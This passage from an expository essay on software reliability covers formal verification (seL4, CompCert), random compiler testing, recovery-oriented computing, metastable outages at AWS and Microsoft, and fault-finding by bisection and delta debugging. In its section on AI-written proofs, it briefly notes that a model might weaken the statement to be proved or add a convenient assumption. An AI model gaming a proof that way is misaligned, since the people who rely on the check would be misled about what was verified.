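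Parnas's evidence for this was slight. A good programmer could write the indexing program in a week or two, and the better design had succeeded only in undergraduate class projects. He said it was a subjective judgment that this design was easier to understand. He also admitted that he had made a mistake in it by specifying that the shifting module would supply the shifted lines in a particular order, which the other modules didn't need and which ruled out some good ways of building the program. If Parnas could reveal too much in a program this small, the designers of large systems will do it often, and other modules will come to rely on what they reveal. The rule also doesn't help with a change that nobody foresaw, because the decision that has to change may be spread over many modules.

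### What tests of modules detect

A *unit test* runs one module by itself and compares its output with the right answer. In the shop, a unit test of the delivery calculator with an order of exactly £50 would expose the faulty comparison and show the maintainer which module to open. Unit tests can't reveal a mismatch between modules. If the voucher module starts to report totals in pence while the delivery calculator still treats them as pounds, both will pass their own tests. A customer who spends £5 will then get free delivery, because the calculator reads 500 pence as £500.

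An *integration test* runs several modules together and would reveal the confusion over pence on almost any small order. It helps less in locating the fault, since any of the modules could contain it. It also misses faults in combinations the testers didn't think to try. For example, two customers trying to buy the last teapot in the same second may expose a fault that no test with a single customer can reach.

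A *regression test* is a test that engineers keep and run again after every change, as Brooks recommended. A voucher test would have caught the correction to the delivery charge that stopped the shop's vouchers from working. But regression tests miss whatever nobody wrote a test for, and they can also preserve a fault. If the programmer who wrote the £50 comparison also wrote its test, the test may require a delivery charge on a £50 order, and will then fail when somebody corrects the comparison.

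Dijkstra's objection that testing can't show that bugs are absent applies to all of these tests. The strongest form of the modular view relies instead on mathematical proof, which can cover every input.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the central part of an operating system. It has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can damage every other program on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that the seL4 kernel's C code does exactly what its specification says. Besides its 8,700 lines of C, the kernel has 600 lines of assembly code, a more direct way of writing instructions for a processor.

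They worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The first, an abstract specification, states what each operation does but not how. The second, which a program translated from a working prototype, adds the algorithms and data structures. The third is the C code. The team proved that the detailed specification never does anything the abstract one rules out, then proved the same of the C code against the detailed specification. People wrote the proofs, which are about 200,000 lines long, and a computer checked every step. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists buffer overflows, a common fault that attackers often exploit, among the errors that cannot occur as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

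Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another type of processor had found 16 defects. Verification found another 144. Most were simple, such as typing errors, misreadings of the specification and missing checks, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened it to attack. Klein and colleagues observe that ordinary testing may miss more of the obvious faults than people expect.

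Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The seL4 team estimated that redoing the proof with those tools would take about six person-years. The largest systems, such as missile defence, are much longer programs than seL4. One official estimate put missile-defence software at ten million lines or more. If effort grew only in proportion to length, proving ten million lines would take nearly 13,000 person-years, based on the 11 spent on the part of the proof specific to seL4.

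It would probably grow faster than that. About 80% of what the team proved concerned invariants, conditions that every operation must preserve, such as "every link in this list points to the right neighbour". An operation anywhere in the kernel could break one, so each invariant must be checked against the whole kernel. Kernels are hard to divide into independent modules, and Klein and colleagues say that a kernel's subsystems usually depend heavily on one another.

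Later changes to the kernel gave the team a rough measure of how much extra work coupling causes. Local changes to the code took effort in proportion to their size. A new operation that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. But a new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages broke assumptions in many parts of the kernel. Adding it changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year of new proof work, or 17% of the original proof effort.

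If code has been proved to meet its specification, a change that makes it depart from that specification breaks the proof, and the maintainer finds out before any user does. The new-fault rate r is therefore effectively zero for this kind of fault, however tightly coupled the code is. Tight coupling still causes extra work, but in redoing proofs instead of fixing regressions, and an owner without the resources to redo the proof can't safely make the change.

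### A verified compiler among ordinary ones

Compilers translate the code programmers write into instructions for a processor. They are among the most heavily tested programs, and one of them, CompCert, has a proof that most of its translation is correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside ten unverified compilers.

Csmith is a tool that generates random C programs. Each program does an arbitrary computation and prints a number that summarises the result. Csmith avoids 191 kinds of operation to which the C standard gives no meaning, so all correct compilers should produce programs that print the same number. If one compiler's version prints a different number, that compiler is probably wrong, and testers can discover this without knowing the right answer in advance.

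In three years of random testing, Yang and colleagues reported 325 previously unknown compiler faults. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. They concluded that fixed collections of tests, the main way developers check compilers, are inadequate. But random testing helped with repair, since developers corrected most of the faults reported in GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

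CompCert also had faults, but in different places. Six silent mistranslations came from its front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not then cover. In two other cases CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too big for the space available, because its model of the processor left out the limit. Csmith found no mistranslations in the middle of CompCert, where verified code rearranges programs to make them faster, although it found faults in that part of every other compiler. About six years of processor time went into testing CompCert, and by early 2011 its newest development version was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith could find no mistranslations.

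A random tester can stop finding faults while ones it cannot detect remain. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) note that other methods found large numbers of faults in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had apparently stopped finding them. So the six years of testing do not show that CompCert's middle section was free of faults. The comparison is still good evidence for the value of proof, because the same tool, with the same limitations, found faults in the middle sections of all the other compilers.

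### Proofs that AI writes

Most of the effort behind seL4 went into writing proofs, and language models can now do some of that work. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and a proof that the program met the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, and on 27% in Lean, which leaves more of the proof to its author. On the simpler task of completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

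Language models are better suited to writing proofs than to most programming, because their mistakes in proofs do little harm. A proof checker applies fixed rules no matter who wrote the proof, so it rejects a wrong proof and only some computing time is wasted. Somebody still has to check that the model proved the right statement, without weakening it or adding an assumption that makes the proof easier.

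These results don't yet show that proving a kernel correct now takes little work. The tasks were mostly small, self-contained programs, while the part of seL4's proof that took the most work was the invariants spanning the whole kernel. Later models have probably improved on the 2025 scores. If they can also repair a proof after each change, the person-year of work that seL4's message permission required could shrink to days, and this kind of maintenance could become practical for much larger systems.

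### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The officers who met to assess it were sceptical, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith used this case in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to argue that no proof can show that a program will do what people want.

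Like Parnas, Smith pointed out that the specification may be wrong. People base both the specification and the program on a simplified model of the world, and proving the program correct doesn't test that model against the world. If the designers at Thule had proved their program correct, they would have proved only that it met a specification that didn't mention the moon. Smith thought computer scientists should call what such a proof establishes "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

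He showed how easily this happens with a program meant to factor a number. The specification requires the program, given C, to find A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the programmer rules out 1, a new version that returns −1 and −14 would still comply. Specifying a physical object is no easier. A contract for a refrigerator might give its temperature, price and power consumption but omit the requirement that it not throw things across the kitchen when someone opens the door.

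Klein and colleagues concede that the proof of seL4 does not guarantee that the kernel behaves as its users expect. They argue that people can check a specification more easily than a program. When both are written in the same notation, seL4's abstract specification is a third as long as the C code, and it uses simpler concepts. This helps people notice mistakes in the specification, but it is much less useful for noticing that a necessary requirement is missing.

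Smith's argument is weaker against repairing programs than against proving them correct. In his factoring example, the programmer can see from each wrong answer what the specification is missing and add it in a line. Such omissions usually appear when a system is in use, and engineers can correct them afterwards as long as the failure was survivable. Smith agreed with Parnas that people come to trust most programs by using them, but could never come to trust a missile defence that way.

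### Where faults remain after a proof

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington used code review and testing to examine IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with published, machine-checked proofs of correctness. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine stops. Despite the proofs, the researchers found 16 faults, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

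The researchers found none of the 16 bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were in the unverified code that connects a verified part to the network and the disk, where the proofs had relied on false assumptions. The others were in the specifications and the verification tools. They then built a testing toolkit aimed at these places, and it could detect 13 of the 16.

Defenders of modular design take this as support for their view. Their view allows for faults, and if those that survive a proof gather at a few known boundaries, a maintainer knows where to look. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists such places, naming the hardware, the assembly code that manages it, and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, says people have carefully reviewed the low-level code by hand.

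Proofs can also be extended to cover more of a system. The original proof of seL4 depended on the compiler being correct. A later tool checks the compiler's output against the C code, which removes that dependence at moderate optimisation settings. After Yang and colleagues reported the faults in CompCert's front end, CompCert's main developer extended its proof to cover more of that code.

This reply is convincing about code. Searching 1,200 lines is far easier than searching 8,700, and the studies of compilers and distributed systems both found the faults roughly where defenders of modular design would have expected them. The reply is weaker about specifications, because a list of assumptions contains only the ones somebody noticed making, and nobody at Thule had listed an assumption about the moon. It also assumes that somebody can write down what each module is supposed to do, which is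 much harder when a module has learned its behaviour from examples.

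## The view that recovery can replace diagnosis

Some engineers doubt that anybody has to find a system's faults, an assumption that pessimists and defenders of modular design share. In its strong form, the engineers' view is that operators can keep a system correct enough by detecting failures and restoring service, even if nobody finds the fault. If the shop's website freezes and a restart brings it back in ten seconds, most customers won't notice, and the owner may never need to know why it froze. A restart also doesn't change the code, so it introduces no new faults, and the new-fault rate r stops mattering.

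### Ten times rarer or ten times shorter

Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, argued that failures of hardware, software and people are inevitable, so designers should put more effort into recovering from them. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley developed this into a programme called *recovery-oriented computing*. Fox (2002), in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, describes faults as facts to cope with instead of problems to solve, and bases the case on a standard formula for availability, the fraction of time that a system is working:

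availability = uptime / (uptime + repair time)

Here uptime is the average time the system runs before it fails, and repair time is the average time needed to restore service. Suppose the shop's site runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes ten hours to restore. Its availability is 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%. If programmers make failures ten times rarer, availability rises to 10,000/10,010, or 99.9%. If they instead cut the repair time to one hour, availability is 1,000/1,001, which is the same. Making failures ten times rarer could mean finding most of the faults in the site, whereas faster recovery may only need a spare server and a good script.

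Recovery time is also easier to measure than time between failures. Fox notes that disk manufacturers quoted an average of 120 years between failures, a claim that only the largest customers could check. Rushby's airliner tests faced the same difficulty. A team can test whether it can restore a service in an hour by rehearsing the recovery and timing it.

Short failures may do less damage than long ones even when they add up to the same time. In April 2002 eBay was largely down for 280 minutes, which made the news. Fox points out that one six-minute outage a week would have given about the same availability (312 minutes of downtime a year) and that few people would have heard about it. Very high availability all but requires automation. The best that anyone achieved in practice, 99.999%, allows about five minutes of downtime a year, and Fox says in *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* that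 this is out of reach if people have to take part in every decision.

The formula counts a system as working whenever it is up, so a shop that overcharges every customer whose order comes to exactly £50 can have 100% availability.

### Programs that stop only by crashing

In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed programs that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. Because any program may crash, developers of ordinary programs have to write recovery code as well as a clean shutdown. In those programs the recovery code seldom runs and is hard to test, so it is often unreliable, whereas a crash-only program runs it at every start. Crashing can also be faster. In an informal comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to reboot cleanly and 48 seconds to reboot after a crash.

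Suppose the shop's delivery calculator worked this way. A separate store that can itself survive a crash would hold the baskets and orders, so the calculator would keep nothing important in its own memory. Every request to it would have a time limit. If the checkout requested a price and got no reply within two seconds, it would report the calculator to a recovery manager, which would kill the calculator without relying on any of its code and start a fresh copy. The checkout would then repeat its request, and the customer would see a slow page instead of an error. This is safe for a price request, but repeating a card payment would charge the customer twice unless each payment carried a number that let the payment module detect repeats.

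In Candea and Fox's prototype, restarting one component took less than a second. When the researchers subjected it to faults, it completed 78% more requests than a version without these small restarts. They observed that detecting and diagnosing a failure sometimes takes longer than repairing it. When restarts are quick, it may therefore be better for a manager to restart every part that might be at fault. Fox describes arranging the parts in a tree, so that a manager can restart one part or a whole branch. These partial restarts cut the recovery time of a satellite ground station's software by a factor of three to four.

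A restart works when the failure depended on temporary conditions, such as a slow memory leak or two requests whose timing happened to conflict. Candea and Fox cite studies that found such intermittent faults to be a main source of downtime in large systems. But if an apostrophe in a customer's name crashes the calculator, repeating the request after a restart will crash it again. Candea and Fox say that their design does not handle errors in the data, and that it may be impractical for work that doesn't consist of short, repeatable requests.

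### Containing a bad change

Many failures begin with a change to the system, and operators can limit the damage without understanding the failure. Suppose the shop's programmers rewrite the delivery calculator. They first release it to perhaps 1% of customers and compare the results with everyone else's, which engineers call a canary release. Suppose also that the new version overcharges on orders of exactly £50, which make up one in 500 of the shop's 10,000 daily orders. A full release would overcharge about 20 customers a day, while the 1% release overcharges about one every five days. But the 1% release is also slow to expose the fault, because it handles only 100 orders a day and has an 18% chance of including a £50 order on any given day. It may never expose a fault that appears only when the whole system is busy.

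If the new version does worse, the programmers *roll back*, which means returning the system to an earlier version or state known to work. They only have to know that the trouble started with the change. A company can also roll back an AI model if it has kept the earlier version. Rollback gets harder with time, as the new version saves data in forms that the old one can't read and other changes come to depend on the new version. Fox's colleagues went further and tried giving a mail server an undo function that let its operators reverse their own mistakes. Fox reports that operator error caused more than half of the outages in two surveys.

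While a part is failing, the rest of the site has to work without it. If the delivery calculator stops responding, the checkout can stop calling it for a minute and charge everyone a flat delivery rate. Without this isolation, requests waiting for the calculator pile up until they use the memory the rest of the site needs.

A second copy of the calculator can take over from the first. If each copy is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, which is 53 minutes a year instead of 88 hours. But if the copies run the same program, an order that crashes one will crash the other.

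This recovery machinery is also software, so it can have faults too, and it runs mostly in emergencies. Fox's group therefore built a tool that deliberately made programs' calls to a standard library fail, to see which programs handled the failures. By 2011 the video company Netflix was deliberately causing failures in its live service with a program called Chaos Monkey, which switched off randomly chosen servers. It ran during working hours, when engineers were available if the automatic recovery failed. Such tests are good at exposing recovery code that has never worked, but they cover only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to inject.

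### Metrics, logs and traces

None of these measures starts until a person or program detects a failure. Operators rely on three kinds of record. A *metric* is a number that the system reports at regular intervals, such as refund requests per hour. If these jump from three an hour to thirty at 2 p.m., the metric shows that something is wrong and when it started, but not which orders it affected. A *log* records individual events, for instance that order 4812 came to £50.00 and that the site added £3.95 for delivery. A *trace* follows a single request through every module it visits and times each step, which can also help engineers locate faults. For example, it might show that a page took five seconds because the voucher module spent four of them waiting for the database.

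An alert usually compares a metric with a limit that somebody chose. If the shop's alert goes off at twenty refund requests an hour, twenty overcharged customers spread over a day won't set it off, and most of them won't notice an extra £3.95. A check that recalculated every delivery charge independently would catch the fault, but a programmer who thought of writing one would probably have tested the £50 case already. Logs and traces are less limited, because engineers can search them afterwards for patterns that nobody anticipated, as long as the system recorded the relevant details.

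For some failures, nobody knows what to measure. Sommerville and colleagues write that no indicator before the Flash Crash suggested the markets were becoming unstable. They also doubt that automatic recovery can be enough in systems with many owners, because what one user regards as a failure may not affect another. In their view, human operators have to interpret such failures and step in.

### Parnas's four conditions

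In his 1985 essays on missile defence, Parnas considered what engineers called "fail-soft" software, which keeps working after part of it fails. He had seen it succeed only where engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, component failures were rare and statistically independent, the system had spare capacity, and any deadlines were soft, so that missing one did no lasting harm. He thought the missile-defence software met none of these conditions.

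Most online services meet the last condition. A customer can wait a minute for a delivery price, though a missile defence system can't pause during an attack. Experience also gives operators a fair idea of which disks and network links will fail. The other two conditions are more fragile, and one can undermine the other. Suppose ten servers share the shop's traffic, each working at 85% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine take over its work and run at 94%. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%, so they fail too. At 50% of capacity, the shop could lose five servers before the rest were full. Failures are therefore independent only when there is enough spare capacity, and an owner who wants to save money is likely to cut it.

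### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Engineers who restart a system or roll back a change assume that the system will work again once the trigger of the failure is gone. A *metastable failure*, however, sustains itself after its trigger is gone. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) provided a common framework for these failures and wrote that they are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict.

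One common form is the retry storm. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task then takes up part of the machine and cuts its capacity to 600. Requests queue for so long that the programs that sent them give up waiting and send them again. With every request sent twice, the load is 1,400 a second. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400. Requests therefore keep timing out and being resent, and the service runs at full capacity, largely on requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

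If each sender tries twice, the service is safe from this trap only when its normal load is below 500 requests a second, because it can then handle double the traffic. If each sender tries four times, the limit is 250. To escape the trap, operators have to turn traffic away. If they admit only 350 of the 700 original requests a second, the doubled load is 700, so the queue drains and the repeats stop. Operators can then gradually let everyone back in. Candea and Fox warned that, in their own design, repeated requests could overload a part that was recovering and make it fail again.

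Companies run services above the safe limit because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the two together serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database, and the cache can refill only as fast as the database answers.

To find out how often this happens, Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports. They found 21 metastable failures and added one from Twitter, making 22 at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade were metastable failures. Engineers' errors, including faulty configurations and undetected bugs, triggered about 45% of the 22 failures, and sudden increases in load contributed to about 35%. Repeated requests sustained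 more than half of the failures. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days.

The survey can't show what share of all failures are metastable. Companies publish reports on their worst outages, not on the thousands of occasions when a restart worked within a minute, and Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement where a report left out details. The survey does show that removing the trigger is sometimes not enough. It also gives the recovery view some support, because in over 55% of the cases engineers reduced the load directly, by throttling or dropping requests, which doesn't require finding a fault in the code. Huang and colleagues say that the root cause of a metastable failure is the way the whole system behaves under load, not a particular bug. To recover from such a failure, operators have to understand what is keeping it going.

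Rehearsal helps only to a limited extent. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues say in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that engineers can't feasibly test a system for this weakness unless they first narrow down the enormous range of conditions to test.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia started an outage that lasted more than fourteen hours (AWS, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, 2025). Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database that programs find by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS uses two programs to update the directory automatically. The Planner regularly lists the servers that should receive traffic, and three copies of the Enactor put the latest list into the directory. The copies work independently in separate locations, so that the directory stays up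 to date if one fails.

That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. It checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it reached DynamoDB's main entry, a second Enactor had installed a much newer list and begun deleting very old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one, and the second then deleted that old list as part of its clean-up, leaving DynamoDB's entry with no addresses. Engineers call this kind of fault, in which the result depends on which process acts first, a *race condition*. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped all three Enactors from making further updates, so the automation could not repair the entry.

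The entry went blank at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the trouble to the DNS records within 50 minutes and restored them by 2:25 a.m., and customers could reach the database again by 2:40. The engineers restored service without correcting the race condition. When AWS published its account, it had switched off the automation worldwide and still planned to fix the race condition before turning the automation back on. Up to this point, the outage is a good example of service recovering before the fault is repaired.

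Most of the outage came afterwards. AWS rents out servers through a service called EC2. The program that manages EC2's physical machines has to renew a short agreement, or lease, with each one, which requires DynamoDB. During the outage many leases ran out. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them all at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out before it could finish, so it put them back in the queue and started again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It looks like a metastable failure, because the overload continued after the missing addresses were restored.

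AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines that ran the manager, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 the manager held a lease on every server. The delay had also created a backlog of network settings, so some new servers started without working connections. These servers failed automatic health checks, which removed machines from service and then put them back when the next check passed. The switching overloaded the checking system, and an automatic response then removed more capacity. Connection errors had begun at 5:30, but AWS's monitoring didn't detect the problem until 6:52. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic response, which was part of the recovery machinery, and the errors stopped.

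### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

The recovery view faces a harder test in the 12 November 2026 outage of Microsoft 365, which includes the Outlook email service. Exchange Online, the part that handles email, was down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a dormant defect in Windows that affected only the configuration used on the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online. The defect came from a fix that Microsoft had written for those servers. ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft released the fix gradually over several weeks from July, and that it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

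Three ordinary conditions exposed the defect. About 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the same gateway about fifteen hours earlier, and North America reached its busiest time of day. Servers stopped responding, and the system automatically sent their traffic to others, which then became overloaded. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* (2026).

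Microsoft had nearly every mechanism in the recovery toolkit. The staged release missed the defect because the conditions that exposed it didn't arise for months. Load tests missed it because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate problem stopped them working. Microsoft's usual rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a change that was several months old, so engineers had to build an update that restored the earlier code. When they brought repaired servers back, waiting traffic immediately overloaded them. This looks much like a metastable failure, but it isn't a clean case because the defect that helped start it was still on many of the servers.

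In this outage, recovery had to wait for diagnosis. For about three hours Microsoft could not rule out a surge in traffic as the main problem, according to the timeline in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The need to identify the defect prolonged the outage, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Each server then had to leave service, restart, take the update, restart again and rejoin the others. Restarts alone could not have kept the service up, because heavy traffic would have set off the unfixed fault again.

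### What a restart cannot undo

Microsoft says it permanently lost no business messages, because it queued them and delivered them late. But International Business Times reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations and that the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals. A cancelled operation can take place later, though the patient may be worse by then. Other failures are harder to reverse. A system can't recall an email that went to the wrong person, and restoring a database won't retrieve records that a thief has already copied.

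Rolling back software before anyone understands a fault can make the failure worse, as happened at the American stockbroker Knight Capital over 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its technicians had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders set off an obsolete program that bought and sold shares without stopping. Not knowing the cause, the technicians removed the new software from the other seven servers, which still contained the obsolete program, and it began trading there as well. No later recovery could cancel most of the trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

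Sometimes there is no good version to return to. The shop's £50 fault may have been in the delivery calculator from the start, so every earlier version has it too. An old version may lack a security fix, so going back to it lets attackers in. It may also be out of date, like a payroll program written before a change in tax law. And the earlier state may have depended on people as well as software. Reinstalling the program that Canada's Phoenix pay system replaced would not have brought back the pay advisers who had made it work.

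## Whether the fault can be found

If neither a restart nor a rollback fixes the problem, engineers have to find the fault. A large system has many places where the fault could be, but a good test rules out many of them at once. The difficulty of finding it therefore depends less on the system's size than on how much each test narrows the search and how reliable the results are.

### Halving the history

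Suppose the shop's site worked in January and fails in June, and programmers made 1,024 changes in between. They can rebuild the site as it stood after the first 512 changes and test it. If it works, a later change caused the failure, and if it fails, one of the first 512 did. Either way, 512 possible causes remain. The next test leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. This method is called *bisection*, and Git, the program that most programmers use to store the versions of their code, has a command for it.

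Doubling the number of changes adds only one test, so a million changes need twenty. Bisection requires an early version that works, so it can't find a fault that has been there from the start. The versions in between must also run well enough to test. Even then, bisection finds the change that started the failure, which may not contain the fault. For example, a new page layout might expose an old mistake in the delivery calculator by sending it an empty postcode for the first time.

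### A failure that appears once in a hundred runs

Bisection also assumes that a faulty version fails when tested. An *intermittent* failure appears only on some runs, often because it depends on timing. If a faulty version fails once in 100 runs on average, one clean run is almost no evidence that a version is sound. Even 100 clean runs are weak evidence, because a faulty version has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing them.

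If each run has a 1% chance of showing the failure, the tester needs 459 runs to have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. Ten steps of bisection could then need 4,590 runs instead of ten. The table assumes each run takes a minute.

| How often a faulty version fails | Runs per test | Longest time for ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 1 | 10 minutes |
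| 1 run in 10 | 44 | 7 hours |
| 1 run in 100 | 459 | 3 days |
| 1 run in 10,000 | about 46,000 | 320 days |
| 1 run in 1,000,000 | about 4.6 million | 88 years |

These are upper limits, because a tester can stop as soon as she sees the failure. But if she passes a faulty version, the search moves to the wrong half of the history, and all later tests take place there. If ten tests are each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are right could be only 90%. Making the whole search 99% reliable takes about 688 runs per test.

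A thousand machines would cut the 88 years to about a month. Making the failure more frequent usually helps more. An engineer who suspects a race condition, like the one behind the AWS outage, can deliberately delay one of the processes, which may turn a one-in-a-million failure into one that happens nearly every time. Engineers can also record the order in which a program's threads (the tasks it runs side by side) ran, and replay it. *An introduction to Delta Debugging* describes DejaVu, a tool that does this for Java programs. Once engineers can replay a failing run, the failure is no longer intermittent. Intermittent failures remain a serious obstacle when engineers can neither guess nor record the conditions that cause them.

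### Cutting down the input

In July 1999, the Mozilla web browser's bug database held more than 370 open reports that nobody had simplified. Each might describe a crash on a page with hundreds of lines, of which perhaps one triggered the crash. The engineers were so far behind that they asked for volunteers to trim the pages by hand, and offered a signed T-shirt for every twenty reports.

In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002), Zeller and Hildebrandt automated this work with *delta debugging*. The method needs an input that makes the program fail and an automatic test that recognises the failure. The algorithm splits the input in half and tests each half alone. If one half still causes the failure, it discards the other. If neither does, it splits the input into quarters, tests each quarter alone, and then tests the whole input with each quarter removed. Whenever a smaller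 input still causes the failure, the algorithm continues with that input; otherwise it divides the input into smaller pieces. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear.

Suppose a program crashes on an eight-line file because of the combination of lines 1, 7 and 8. Neither half of the file contains all three, so no quarter does either. But the file still causes the crash without lines 3 and 4, then without 5 and 6 as well, and finally without line 2. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier draft of the paper, reports 19 tests for this example, which has 256 possible subsets of lines.

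Delta debugging doesn't always find the smallest input that causes the failure. If a program rejects unmatched brackets, removing either bracket of a pair makes the failure disappear, so the algorithm may keep both even if neither is needed. Finding the smallest input with certainty might require testing all 2ⁿ subsets of the original input's n elements. Delta debugging takes at most n² + 3n tests. In the best case, where one element causes the failure and every piece that contains it also fails, it takes at most about 2 log₂ n.

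Zeller and Hildebrandt tried the algorithm on a real Mozilla crash. The user who reported it had gone to a search page, set the print margins to 0.50, printed to a file, and then repeated these steps. A recording of the crash contained 95 user actions, such as key presses and mouse movements. After 82 automatic runs of the browser, the algorithm had reduced these to three, which opened the print dialog and clicked the Print button. The margins and the second printing were irrelevant. The algorithm then cut the page from 896 lines to one in 57 runs. Together, the two reductions took 139 runs and 35 minutes on a computer that was ordinary at the time. For 896 lines, the algorithm needs about 20 tests at best and about 805,000 at worst, while checking every subset would take a number of tests with 270 digits. Trimming the remaining line character by character showed that printing any page with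 a selection list crashed the browser.

The method needs many tests for some failures. One program crashed on any input with more than about 2,120 characters in a row without a line break. Because the crash depended on all of those characters, the algorithm had to try removing each in turn, which took more than 11,000 tests. At a tenth of a second per test, that takes about 20 minutes, but at an hour per test it would take more than a year. Zeller also warns that a shortened input may trigger a different fault from the original one, so the test should check where the program crashed as well as whether it did.

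A short failing input does not by itself show where the fault is. When Zeller used the method on a crash in the GCC compiler, it reduced a 755-character program to 77 characters, but he could not tell from these where in GCC the mistake was. He got closer with a variant that looks for the smallest difference between an input that works and one that fails. In 59 tests, it found that deleting two characters, which removed one assignment, prevented the crash. This suggested which step of the compiler might be at fault. The algorithm also works on settings. Switching on all 31 GCC options that affected optimisation stopped the crash, and seven tests were enough to find one option that stopped it by itself.

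### Thirty-two ways to break a circuit

Delta debugging changes a program's input without looking inside the program. Engineers who know how the parts connect can also measure what passes between them. In 1987 two papers turned reasoning from such connections and measurements into a general method, *model-based diagnosis*. Reiter, in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, defined the problem as finding which parts, if they were behaving abnormally, would explain why a system isn't doing what it should. De Kleer and Williams, in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, built a program that solved such problems for electronic circuits.

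Their example has three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier receives a 2 and a 3, so it should output 6. The first adder sums the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and the second sums those of multipliers 2 and 3, so both adders should output 12. The first adder outputs 10, and the second outputs 12.

Each part is either working or broken, so n parts have 2ⁿ possible combinations, and these five have 32. The first adder's output of 10 shows that at least one of the first adder, multiplier 1 and multiplier 2 is broken, because if all three worked the sum would be 12. The second adder's output is correct, but it also rules out some combinations. If the first adder and multiplier 1 work, multiplier 2 must have produced 4. If multiplier 3 and the second adder also work, the second output should be 4 + 6 = 10. It was 12, so at least one of the two adders, multiplier 1 and multiplier 3 is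 broken.

Of the 32 combinations, 27 are consistent with both findings, which sounds like little progress. But every one of the 27 includes at least one of just four basic explanations:

- the first adder is broken
- multiplier 1 is broken
- multiplier 2 and the second adder are both broken
- multipliers 2 and 3 are both broken

De Kleer and Williams's program tracks only these minimal explanations, which are usually far fewer than the combinations, and then chooses the next measurement. If each part has a 1% chance of being broken, each of the single faults is about a hundred times as likely as either pair, so the best measurement is the output of multiplier 1. If it isn't 6, that multiplier is broken. If it is 6, the odds are about fifty to one that the fault is in the first adder rather than in one of the two pairs. Measuring multiplier 2 would be nearly useless, because its output should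 be 6 whichever of the two likely faults is present.

The program makes this choice by calculating *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible explanations have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Entropy is 0 when one explanation is certain, 1 when two are equally likely, and 2 when four are. For each possible measurement, the program calculates the average entropy that would remain, and it recommends the measurement with the lowest average.

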